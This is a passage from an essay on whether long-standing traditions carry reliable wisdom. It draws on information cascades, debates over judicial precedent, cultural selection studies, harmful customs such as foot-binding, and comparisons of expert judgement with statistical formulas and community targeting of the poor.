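| Accuracy of each person | Majority of 3, independent | Majority of 101, independent | Cascade of any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 84% | 56.6% |
| 65% | 71.8% | 99.9% | 69.4% |
| 75% | 84.4% | over 99.9% | 80.8% |

A thousand farmers growing the same bean may therefore be slightly worse evidence than a vote among three farmers who had never seen one another's fields. When *p* is 0.55, copying starts after fewer than three people on average, and the chance that it hasn't started after ten is below 0.1 per cent, even though each farmer still makes the best use of what he or she can see.

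A respected founder can make this worse. If Ann's hint is even slightly more reliable than the others', Ben should follow her regardless of his own, so the whole custom depends on her judgement alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone after Ben would be better off if Ann's hint were slightly less reliable than the rest, because Ben would then use his own hint as well.

Real traditions can do better than this model in two ways. If farmers pass on what they noticed as well as what they did, evidence keeps accumulating, and enough bad reports will eventually change people's behaviour. This also supports Godwin's view that people should remember the reasons for a rule. The model also gives farmers only a yes-or-no choice, which hides most of what they think. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by Lee that when people can choose from a continuous range, behaviour generally converges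 on the right action. A village that can move its grazing date by a day or two each year may thus learn more from its ancestors than one that must either keep or abolish a rule. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), similarly finds that people can pool information efficiently by watching others, but that a cascade blocks learning completely.

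Cascades are also fragile because the custom contains so little information. A public report less reliable than one farmer's hint can make people think for themselves again. A custom that has survived centuries of bad harvests and questioning is therefore unlikely to be a pure cascade. It may have real merits, but punishment for dissenters or the convenience of everyone doing the same thing could also have kept it going.

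### The argument in American law

American constitutional lawyers have debated the many-minds argument in detail because judges have to decide how much weight to give people who decided before them. In a 1996 article (reprinted in part in the American Constitution Society's *It Is a Constitution We Are Expounding*, 2009), David Strauss defended precedent, mainly against originalism, the view that the Constitution means what it meant to the people who adopted it. He thinks American constitutional law has grown mostly as the English common law did, through one decision after another, and that this is good.

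Strauss's main reason is humility. Judges should hesitate to reject conclusions that people reached thoughtfully and in good faith, especially if later generations have reaffirmed "or at least accepted" them. He gives more weight to a recent precedent that develops older ones than to an ancient one nobody has reconsidered, because he doesn't respect age for its own sake. He would let judges abandon a tradition when they are very confident that it is wrong, as the Supreme Court did in 1954 when it ruled against racially segregated schools.

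The words "at least accepted" are the weak part of this argument. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a provision can last for generations after most people have stopped wanting it. Strauss also argues that a settled text saves people from fighting over every question again, which avoids this difficulty but is a reason to keep a rule whether or not anyone wise chose it.

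In *Burkean Minimalism*, Sunstein (2006) describes judges who decide cases narrowly, respect long-standing practices and distrust their own moral theories. He thinks this approach is strongest when following the original meaning would lead to intolerable results, established traditions are generally just or at least acceptable, and judges are poor at building theories. He accepts that a tradition's wisdom depends on Condorcet's condition that most of its followers were more likely to be right than wrong.

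One of Sunstein's examples shows how hard it can be to count the minds that approved a practice. Congress added the words "under God" to the Pledge of Allegiance in 1954, and some parents challenged them in court more than fifty years later. Millions of children have recited the words since 1954, but a seven-year-old who repeats what the teacher says isn't judging whether they are constitutional. Many adults may also have thought about the practice and support it, but the number of recitations doesn't show that.

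Sunstein also distinguishes using tradition as a shield, to defend an old practice against a legal challenge, from using it as a sword, to strike down a new law that departs from tradition. Vermeule (2007), in *Common-Law Constitutionalism and the Limits of Reason*, argues that the many-minds argument can't justify using tradition as a sword. The argument compares many past judges with one judge today, but a court that strikes down a statute overrules a legislature, which has many minds too. Only about 110 justices had ever sat on the Supreme Court when Vermeule was writing, and only a few of them had taken part in any one line of cases.

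Congress seems to have a mathematical advantage over the Supreme Court. If each of the 435 members of the House of Representatives had a 55 per cent chance of being right and voted independently, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. With nine justices who were each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time. Vermeule also points out that legislators have large staffs, vote at nearly the same time and learn from earlier statutes, much as judges learn from earlier cases.

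But members of Congress often don't judge independently either. Vermeule acknowledges that they often defer to specialist committees, and they often vote with their party too. If most of them follow a few leaders, 435 votes may reflect only a handful of separate judgements. Competence is also a problem when a law harms people who have no say in choosing the legislature. In the states that segregated their schools, most legislators owed their seats to white voters, so adding more such legislators wouldn't have made the majority more likely to be right about what segregation did to Black children.

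Judges can share a bias too. Vermeule suggests that lawyers may all tend to overvalue legal procedure because of their training. Mistakes in a large group cancel out only when they point in different directions, so a shared bias remains even if every member is an expert.

### The paradox of deference

Vermeule's most damaging objection is what he calls the Burkean paradox. Suppose judges follow precedent because they believe it contains the wisdom of many earlier judges. If those earlier judges followed precedent for the same reason, they added nothing to it, and it contains only the wisdom of the few who decided before the habit began. Deferring may still be each judge's best chance of getting the current case right. But only judges who work the problem out afresh, at some risk of error, add to the common stock of knowledge that deferring judges draw on.

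Traditions therefore depend on people who don't fully believe in them. Vermeule cites research suggesting that overconfident people are useful to a group because they act on what they know when a more modest person would copy others. Hayek likewise wanted a few people to break customs so that others could see what happened.

The paradox limits what age adds to a tradition, but it doesn't make the tradition worthless. If a hundred people judged a custom independently and a thousand then copied them, the custom still has a hundred independent judgments behind it. Strauss's preference for reconsidered precedents also helps, if judges do reconsider them. A judge adds a vote when she writes that she would reach the same result without the precedent, but not when she writes that it binds her.

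Counting votes properly can also favour a rule that the courts have dropped. Vermeule imagines nine justices who unanimously adopt a rule and a later nine who overrule it by five votes to four. The rule is no longer law, but thirteen of the eighteen justices supported it. If they were all equally competent and answering the same question, a later judge interested only in accumulated wisdom should revive it.

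A partial answer to the paradox is that most people follow a custom only until they have strong evidence against it. In the farmers' case, every hint is equally weak, so nobody ever has enough evidence to abandon the custom. If people occasionally found overwhelming evidence against a custom and were free to act on it, a long period in which nobody abandoned the custom would suggest that nobody had found such evidence. The custom would then gain some support even from the generations that merely went along with it.

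### When the question has changed

People who judged a custom at different times may not have been answering the same question. Vermeule gives the example of a court that asks whether the death penalty offends "evolving standards of decency". A ruling from a generation ago is some evidence about today's standards, but the earlier judges weren't ruling on them. Any system of precedent also changes the question, because every court after the first asks how much weight the first decision deserves as well as what the rule should be.

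Old judgements lose value quickly when circumstances change. Suppose each generation has a one-in-ten chance of a change that makes the opposite choice right. A judgement that was 90 per cent reliable at first will be only about 54 per cent reliable ten generations later. Vermeule adds that even constantly improving precedent can stay far from the best rules if the world changes faster than the courts. The many-minds argument is therefore stronger for customs about matters that change little, such as which local mushrooms are poisonous, than for rules about banking or medicine.

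### Feedback from results

The best reply for Burke is to appeal to how well a custom has worked rather than how many people approved of it. Strauss says that traditions embody "a kind of rough empiricism", because people have lived with them in varied circumstances and found them at least good enough. On this view, a custom's long survival can count in its favor even if its followers didn't form independent opinions of it, as long as bad results would have made them change it.

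Suppose a village has stored its grain in the same way for sixty years without losing a harvest. If an unsafe method had a 1 in 20 chance of spoiling the grain each year, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of lasting sixty years without a loss. The record is therefore strong evidence that the method is safe, even if one ancestor chose it on a whim and everybody since has copied her. But if the yearly chance were only 1 in 150, an unsafe method would have a 67 per cent chance of the same record, which would then be very weak evidence of safety.

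Bikhchandani and colleagues found that news about results can correct a cascade. When each person's hint is 75 per cent accurate, people have settled on the right choice by the thousandth person about 81 per cent of the time. With an average of one further public hint along the way, the figure rises to 86 per cent, and with an average of ten, to 98 per cent. If independent public hints keep arriving, people eventually settle on the right choice.

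They also describe a real case that may have worked like this. Between 1945 and 1949, a researcher followed 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village after a hybrid seed was introduced that yielded three times as much as the old one. By 1947, 60 per cent of them were planting it. Two years later only 3 per cent were, because the villagers had decided the new maize tasted worse.

Conditions in that village were about as good for learning as they could be. The growers soon tasted the result, knew which seed was responsible, could compare it with the old maize, and were free to switch back. Mill's objection still applies where people have only ever tried one practice, because they have nothing to compare it with. Sowell's warning about feedback that decision-makers can safely ignore also still applies. Black parents could see what segregated schools did to their children, but in much of the South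 they couldn't vote.

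## Whether cultural selection keeps the practices that work

The New Mexico growers gave up hybrid maize because they could taste the difference. People often can't tell what a custom does for them, but Hayek thought useful customs would spread anyway, because groups that kept them would grow and other groups would copy them. Researchers have since worked out what this process requires and looked for it in fishing villages, rice terraces and laboratories.

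### What selection needs

*Cultural selection* is the spread of some customs and the loss of others because of their effects on the people or groups who follow them. It can happen only if people follow different customs, learners copy them fairly accurately, and a custom's effects influence how many people take it up. The process must also run faster than circumstances change.

Suppose one farmer in a hundred soaks her seeds before sowing, and her better harvests attract imitators, so that the ratio of soakers to other farmers grows by a tenth in each round of learning. Soaking takes about 96 rounds to spread from 1 per cent of farmers to 99 per cent. That is about a century if farmers copy one another every year, but about 2,400 years if they learn only once, as children, and the climate may have changed by then. Copying errors can also stop the spread. If soaking gains only 3 per cent a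 round and 5 per cent of those who learn it get it wrong, the custom dies out, because 1.03 × 0.95 is less than 1.

Soaking can spread without anyone knowing why it works, because learners only need to notice whose fields do well and copy what that person does. Where success is hard to see, they can copy whoever other people respect. Either way, they also pick up useless habits. For example, a boy who copies the best hunter in camp may copy his lucky charm as well as his arrows.

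A custom can also spread without benefiting its followers. *The Evolution of the Market*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, suggests explaining the survival of rules, "and not of people at all". For example, a sect that requires its members to recruit every evening may outgrow one that requires them to boil their drinking water, even if the recruiters are poorer and sicker.

### Groups that win and members who cheat

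In *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules* (1986), the economist Viktor Vanberg objected to Hayek's reliance on competition between groups. He argued that a rule can be good for a group even though each member would do better by breaking it while the others keep it. Hayek explained why a group of rule-keepers would prosper, but not why its members would go on keeping the rule. Vanberg also pointed out that every market works under particular rules, so evidence that competition between firms gives good results doesn't show that competition between rules does too.

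Suppose two villages, each with 100 people, depend on sea walls. Each person leaves one descendant, plus a fraction equal to the share of their village that helps repair its wall. Helpers leave 0.2 fewer descendants because of the work.

| | Helpers at first | Helpers a generation later | Population a generation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village A | 90% | 89% | 172 |
| Village B | 10% | 8% | 108 |
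| Both together | 50% | 58% | 280 |

The helpers' share of the population falls in each village but rises overall, because village A grows so much faster. The overall rise can't last, since their share keeps falling within village A. If people had moved between the villages until half of each were helpers, the overall share would have fallen at once, to 46 per cent.

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson replied that human groups have ways to stay different from one another. Newcomers tend to adopt local customs, and villagers can punish shirkers. If village A fines shirkers more than they gain by shirking, each member has a personal reason to help. That removes much of what Whitman, in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, calls the "alleged" conflict between group selection and individual choice. Weaker groups needn't die out, because their members can copy or join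 stronger ones.

But villagers can enforce a harmful rule in the same way. Boyd and Richerson made this point in their 1992 paper "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups". Harmful rules must then be weeded out by competition between groups, which is slow. With Joseph Soltis, they estimated in 1995 that between 2 and 31 per cent of local groups in parts of New Guinea broke up or died out in each generation. At those rates, a custom that helped its group would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. Rules about property have existed long enough for this process to affect them, unlike most banking regulations.

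### Cassava and poisonous fish

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected cases in which people seem to follow good practices without knowing why they work. One is preparing bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the starch and fibre from the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but leaves enough poison to damage people's health over years. So a cook who skipped steps would save hours of work and notice no harm.

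Portuguese traders took cassava to Africa without the full technique for detoxifying it, and chronic cyanide poisoning still occurs in parts of the continent centuries later. This supports Henrich's claim that the technique is hard to work out, but it also shows how slow selection can be. Because the harm is delayed, neither a clever cook who skips a step nor the people who copy her will readily notice it.

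In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2021) argue that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works will also struggle to adapt it when materials or surroundings change.

The best-measured case comes from Yasawa Island in Fiji, where large reef fish can carry ciguatera, a group of toxins that can harm a fetus or pass into breast milk. Henrich and Henrich (2010) questioned 60 adults there for *The evolution of cultural adaptations* and found that 58 per cent had suffered fish poisoning. They also showed mothers a list of 17 foods, and more than 87 per cent said that a pregnant woman must not eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark or sea turtle, the most dangerous items on the list.

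From 75 women's accounts of 269 pregnancies, Henrich and Henrich calculated that a woman's yearly risk of fish poisoning was normally 7 per cent. It fell to just under 5 per cent in the last 28 weeks of pregnancy and to 2.7 per cent during breastfeeding. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the taboos were responsible. Nearly everyone kept the taboos, so there was no comparison group of women who ignored them, and mothers may have been more careful in other ways.

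Fewer than 5 per cent of the women said they had learned anything about the taboos from experience. Most had learned them from their mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, and almost a quarter mentioned respected "wise women". According to Henrich's book, many couldn't say what the taboos were for, and those who could gave very different reasons.

Some women also avoided harmless foods such as octopus, pork and freshwater eels. Those who avoided freshwater eels agreed less with the other women about the rest of the list. Henrich and Henrich suspect that these women had received unclear teaching and reasoned by analogy from moray eels.

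Food taboos elsewhere can be harmful. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites research from Asia and Africa on pregnant women who avoid milk, eggs and fruit, and says that such taboos contribute to undernourishment. The Fijian case shows that a society can arrive at a good set of taboos, but it doesn't show that societies usually do.

### Rice and water in Bali

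In Bali, farmers who share a source of irrigation water belong to an association called a *subak*, and a network of water temples coordinates when the subaks plant. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing found that the temple schedules balanced pest control against the supply of water. If neighbouring subaks harvest and flood their fields together, pests have nothing to eat. But flooding a larger area at once takes more water, which may be scarce in the dry season, as *Questionnaire data analysis using information geometry* explains.

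In the early 1970s, Indonesian officials introduced faster-growing rice, fertilisers and pesticides. They also told farmers to replant straight after each harvest instead of following the temple schedules. *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge* summarises Lansing's account of the disaster that followed, in which pests multiplied and water ran short.

The officials changed the seeds, the chemicals and the schedules together, so the failure alone doesn't show how much the schedules had mattered. Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer therefore simulated 172 subaks, each copying whichever neighbour had the best harvest. Subaks soon formed blocks with the same schedule, much like those around the real temples, and yields rose. The simulation shows only that the system could have evolved without a planner.

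Self-interested farmers could also have a reason to follow the schedules. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* notes that each farmer gains by taking as much water as possible. Upstream subaks could keep the water for themselves, but if their downstream neighbours then had to plant at another time, pests would move between the fields and damage both harvests. This answers Vanberg's question about why people would keep the rule. However, Balinese farmers also hold regular meetings to plan their planting and water use, so their success is better evidence of local knowledge that officials ignored than of selection without understanding.

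### A wheel on a track

In an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues measured how well people understood a technology as it improved. French students each had five attempts to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by sliding weights along its four spokes. They worked in chains of five, and each student after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the final attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth. The maximum possible speed was about 154.

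The students then looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth students about 4.5, so measured understanding had not improved even though the wheels had.

In another 14 chains, students also passed on written theories, but their wheels got no faster than those in the other chains. Most of the theories were irrelevant or covered only one of the two factors that mattered. Students who inherited the advice to keep the weights near the hub mostly built balanced wheels and did worse on questions about how an unbalanced wheel can start faster.

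François Osiurak, a French psychologist who thinks technology depends on reasoning about how things work, suspected that the test was flawed because students could answer "no difference", which was never correct. If they assumed that each answer would be right about equally often, they would have chosen "no difference" for a third of the pairs. His team removed the option and wrote longer tests. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that understanding then improved along with the wheels. The flaw can't fully explain the first result, though, because it affected every generation. It would have lowered all the scores and made a rise harder to detect, but it would not necessarily have hidden the rise.

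Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the task in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). The wheels improved again, but scores on the picture test were unrelated to speed. Participants' written theories, which the researchers marked out of 4, improved by about 0.4 points a generation over the first four generations. They conclude that comparing pictures is a poor test of what people learn by building. But everyone after the first person in each chain had read a predecessor's theory, so some of the improvement in the theories may have come from copying.

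Real craftspeople seem to have partial understanding. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed skilled bow makers among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, and compared their beliefs about bow design with engineering research. The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. The Current Biology commentary *Cultural evolution* (2021) says the results suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without people fully understanding why it works. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), the team next wanted to find out which parts of bow-making are associated with causal knowledge and how people learn them.

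### Blind selection and attractive mistakes

The wheel builders saw an exact speed after every attempt, but hardly any custom provides such precise feedback. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025) describes an experiment without such feedback. In a fishing game, 1,093 people chose baits and left advice for later players without learning which fish were really valuable. The researchers passed on advice from successful players more often, so selection took place without the players knowing about it.

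When each bait kept catching the same fish, the odds of players choosing the best bait rose by about 8 per cent a generation. When the baits' effects reversed every generation, the odds did not clearly improve. Players facing these reversals more often passed on which fish to aim for and left their successors to find the right bait. This supports Godwin's view that people should hand down the purpose of a rule, at least when circumstances keep changing.

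Selection can also fail when results are visible. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, asked 480 people to feed nine plants on a screen with blue, yellow or red nutrients. Only the number of plants fed affected the harvest, so the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, the cheapest kind. In half the chains of participants, the plants were grey, and scores rose by about 17 points a generation, towards a best possible average of 774. In the other half, the plants were coloured, and scores did not clearly improve over four generations. The most common solution in these chains was to match the nutrients to the flowers' colours, which cost about five times as much as the best solution.

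People who saw coloured plants chose the highest-scoring adviser 78 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the others did. But the same wrong idea appealed to so many of them that they tried fewer alternatives, which left little variation to select from. Saral and colleagues think this may help explain why practices such as bloodletting lasted so long.

### Customs that hurt the people who keep them

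The American anthropologist Robert Edgerton objected to the assumption that any lasting custom must be useful. His book *Sick Societies* (1992) catalogues customs that harmed the people who followed them. Among the Marind-anim of southern New Guinea, for example, many men had sex with a bride in a ritual that was supposed to promote fertility. The ritual probably spread infections that left women infertile, and the Marind-anim kept up their numbers partly by kidnapping children from other peoples. Their custom survived because neighbours bore much of the harm. Edgerton looked for harmful customs and Henrich for useful ones, so neither collection shows how common each kind is.

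Chinese foot-binding, which crippled girls for about a thousand years, shows how a custom can last even if most families would be better off without it. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie explains it as a convention of the marriage market. In *Social Dynamics of Abandonment of Harmful Practices*, he argues that such practices began in highly unequal ancient empires and then became a requirement for marriage. Once other families expected bound feet, parents who refused to bind their daughter's risked leaving her unmarried.

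Suppose parents value a good marriage for their daughter at 10 and her suffering from foot-binding at -4. If every family with a son insists on bound feet, binding gives the parents a total of 6 and refusing gives them 0. All the parents would prefer that no one practiced binding, because a good marriage would then give them the full 10, but no family can bring that about alone.

Suppose some families pledge not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. If a share *s* of families with sons have pledged, leaving a girl's feet unbound is worth 10*s*, while binding them is worth 10(1 − *s*) − 4. Leaving them unbound becomes the better choice once *s* passes 30 per cent. If the pledging families accepted brides of either kind, the threshold would be 60 per cent. A pledge can also work in a much smaller group if its members mostly marry one another.

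Chinese reformers organised pledges like these in the late nineteenth century. In one rural district south of Beijing, about 99 per cent of women born before 1890 had bound feet, but hardly any of the girls born thirty years later did. Mackie's theory explains both why footbinding lasted so long and why it ended suddenly, though pledges may not have been the only cause of its end. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue from interviews with elderly village women that binding kept girls sitting at handwork such as spinning, and that parents no longer had this reason to bind their daughters' feet when factories made the work unprofitable.

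Mackie expected pledges to help end female genital cutting too, and some villages in Senegal came up with them without having heard of the theory. In UC San Diego Today's *It takes a village or 10*, he says of parents who have their daughters cut, "They do it because they love their daughters." But in 2015 Charles Efferson and colleagues found that many Sudanese communities had a mixture of cut and uncut girls. If cutting were a strict convention, nearly all families in a community or almost none would practise it. Some parents therefore seem to have other reasons for cutting, which a public pledge may not remove.

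Customs can also last because people hide their objections. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*. Ten families might all dislike a custom, but each might abandon it only after a certain number of others have. If those numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the first family stops and nobody follows. If one family that was waiting for two others becomes willing to follow just one, all ten stop. An observer would have seen almost unanimous support shortly before the custom collapsed. Unlike the farmers in an information cascade, these families already know what they want.

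Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested a similar idea in Saudi Arabia. Most young married men privately approved of women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Many men had apparently been going along with what they wrongly believed most other men thought.

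### Useful to whom?

A custom's survival may show only that it suits the people who decide whether to continue it. Parents decided whether to bind their daughters' feet, and the girls suffered most of the pain, so the survival of foot-binding was at best evidence that it suited parents, given what other parents were doing. *Food taboos* reports that many taboos in Papua New Guinea protect people from real or imagined dangers, but some seem to reserve foods for one part of society. Among the Onabasulu and neighbouring peoples, menstruating women may not eat fresh meat, supposedly because traps would otherwise stop working or dogs would lose their sense of smell. Men who believe this have little reason to test it, since they get the meat.

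So a custom's survival is good evidence that it works only if the people who bear its costs meet Mill's conditions of being free to abandon it and having something to compare it with. The effects must also be large or quick enough to influence what people copy, and circumstances must have stayed much the same. The villagers' grazing date could meet these tests if neighbouring commons open on different dates and every household can help to change the rule. Every household would lose if the grass failed, and could see within a season whether it had. But if only the owners of large herds decide the date, a family with one cow might need the grass two weeks earlier and have no say, so the date's survival may show only that it suits the owners of large herds.

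## Written rules and formulas compared with local judgement

A village could set its grazing date by asking its most experienced herder, or by measuring the grass each spring and opening the common when the blades reach a certain height. Nobody seems to have compared these two methods on a common, but researchers have been comparing formulas with experienced people since the 1920s, and economists have more recently run field experiments on similar questions in Indonesia and India.

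### Meehl's question

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked his own profession whether an expert who weighs the facts about a person in her head makes better predictions than a fixed formula that uses the same facts. The task is to predict which of a few things will happen, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole.

The earliest study he found came from Illinois, and Recht (2025) describes it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners, such as their age and whether they had ever held a job, and gave each man one point for every fact in his favour. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one reoffended, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points did. Burgess then compared his method with two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists'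 predictions of success on parole were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the points. Their predictions of failure were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the points. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the points produced a prediction for everyone.

Later studies mostly had similar results. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas did better in 63, experts in 8, and the other 65 showed little difference. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate.

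Recht thinks this follows almost automatically from scoring predictions by their average success. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files, and 70 of them will stay out of trouble. A rule that predicts all of them will stay out of trouble is right 70 times. If a psychiatrist knows that 30 will reoffend and guesses which 30, she will be right about 58 times. She beats the rule only if more than half of the men she picks out do reoffend. If she picks out ten and six of them reoffend, she is right 72 times, but if only four do, she is right 68 times.

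Meehl accepted that an expert may know something that isn't in the file. In his example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this week he has a broken leg. Meehl proposed counting how often an expert is right when she says that a case is different, and ignoring her exceptions if the formula still does better. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended problems, but he wouldn't take an expert's feeling of certainty as evidence.

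Experts also do worse than formulas because they are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe a study in which 29 clinicians used scores from a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then applied those weights mechanically to new patients. The resulting formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, who judged similar cases differently from one day to the next. So part of what each clinician knew could be written as 11 weights, whether or not the clinician could have stated it.

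### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree when they began writing together. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement. As a young man in the Israeli army, he had assessed candidates for officer training, and he stayed confident in his assessments even after the training school's results showed they were nearly worthless. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. They usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem.

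Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander's work meets both conditions fairly well. Long-range political forecasting fails the first. Kahneman and Klein cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experienced experts forecast no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

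Some nurses in intensive care for newborn babies could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and worked out which signs they had noticed. Some signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used these signs to train new nurses. In this case local judgement included knowledge that textbooks lacked, and writing it down let other hospitals use it.

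Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor had a reputation for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Inherited customs can seem to be confirmed in a similar way, if people who break them fall ill from worry or lose their neighbours' help.

Skill at one task also doesn't guarantee skill at another. Kahneman and Klein say that an auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills but bad at spotting fraud, and feel no less confident about the second. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* tested therapists' predictions of whether their patients would stop injuring themselves. The therapists were right 63 per cent of the time and a statistical model 67 per cent, a difference small enough to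 be chance. Here too, confidence was no guide to accuracy, and there was no sign that therapists improved as they treated more patients.

The latest evidence from medicine is more favourable to experts than the older psychological studies were. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors' forecasts with statistical models. They first compared how well each could tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. If one patient will suffer the outcome and another won't, a typical model gives the first a higher risk about 73 per cent of the time, and doctors do so about 71 per cent of the time. In 124 direct comparisons, models did better in 31, doctors in 35, and 58 showed no clear difference.

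Models estimated the size of the risk more accurately than doctors in the four studies that compared this. If a doctor's estimates are accurate, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20 per cent risk of dying will die. A doctor may therefore be good at deciding which patient to see first but worse at judging whether the risk is high enough to justify an operation. The evidence is weak, since 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias. Still, hospital doctors often find out within days what happened to a patient, while a parole psychiatrist may never hear, so the doctors may well have learned more from experience.

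### Neighbours and a formula in Indonesia

Few poor households in Indonesia have payslips, so officials who want to give them money can't simply check their incomes. They can estimate a family's living standard from things that are easy to observe, such as its roof and whether it owns a motorbike, or they can ask the neighbours. In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) compared these methods in 640 neighbourhoods of about 54 households each.

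In a third of the neighbourhoods, chosen at random, government surveyors recorded 49 facts about each household and a formula converted them into a score. In another third, residents met and ranked all the households. A facilitator held up cards naming two households, asked which was better off, pinned the cards in order on a string that ran from richest to poorest, and went on to the next card. The remaining neighbourhoods used a hybrid, in which residents ranked all the households and surveyors then applied the formula to those near the bottom. Each household chosen received a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage.

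The government counted a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 worth of goods per person a day, adjusted for local prices. The formula did slightly better by that standard, but the neighbours did better by most other standards.

| | Formula | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly paid or wrongly left out | 30% | 33% |
| Neighbourhood heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% |
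| Match with measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Match with residents' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Match with how poor people felt | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Cost per neighbourhood, including residents' time | $153 | $110 |

(A match of 1 would mean that two rankings were identical.)

Most of the neighbours' extra mistakes involved households close to the poverty line. The neighbours were at least as good as the formula at finding the very poorest, and Alatas and colleagues calculated that the choice of method would not significantly affect Indonesia's poverty rate. Neither method was very accurate, and even the formula left out about half of the households that counted as poor.

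The residents seem to have disagreed with the government about what poverty is. At the same level of consumption, they ranked widows as poorer than other people and families with influential relatives as richer, perhaps because such families could get help in a bad year. Their rankings also contained some information about consumption that wasn't in the 49 facts. So ignorance probably doesn't explain most of the difference, and some of their "errors" might be correct under a definition of poverty that included security. The experiment can't settle whether the government should accept that definition.

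Alatas and colleagues had worried that local leaders would steer the money to their friends. They found instead that leaders and their relatives were less likely to receive money when neighbours chose, whatever their income. The hybrid, which was meant to guard against favouritism, cost the most, identified the poor no better than the neighbours did and was much less popular than the neighbours' ranking. Tiredness was a bigger problem than favouritism. The meetings lasted an hour and 40 minutes on average, and residents ranked the first few households more accurately than the later ones.

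Residents can say who is poorest in their own neighbourhood, but not whether their neighbourhood is poorer than one on another island. The formula can be used to make that comparison, but the researchers mostly removed this advantage by fixing in advance how many households each neighbourhood could choose. They calculate that if the formula had been used to compare households everywhere, its error rate would have been six percentage points lower than the residents'.

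A second report by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, also called *Targeting the poor*, describes a later trial of a third method, in which households had to apply for help themselves. The programme then reached poorer people than the formula did and cost less to run. People revealed what they knew about their own situation by whether they were willing to apply, which is close to how Hayek thought prices work.

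### Paying neighbours to tell the truth

With only $3 at stake, residents had little reason to lie. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) tested what happens when people have more reason to lie in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*. They put 1,345 owners of very small businesses in the Indian city of Amravati into groups of about five near neighbours. Each owner ranked the group's members by how much profit each would gain from a $100 grant. The researchers then gave grants to a randomly chosen third of the owners.

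On average, a grant raised an owner's monthly profits by 9.4 per cent of the grant's value. For owners whose neighbours had ranked them in the top third, the gain was 24 to 30 per cent. Masetto and Ubfal (2023) checked the analysis in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs* and found one minor coding error that didn't change the conclusions.

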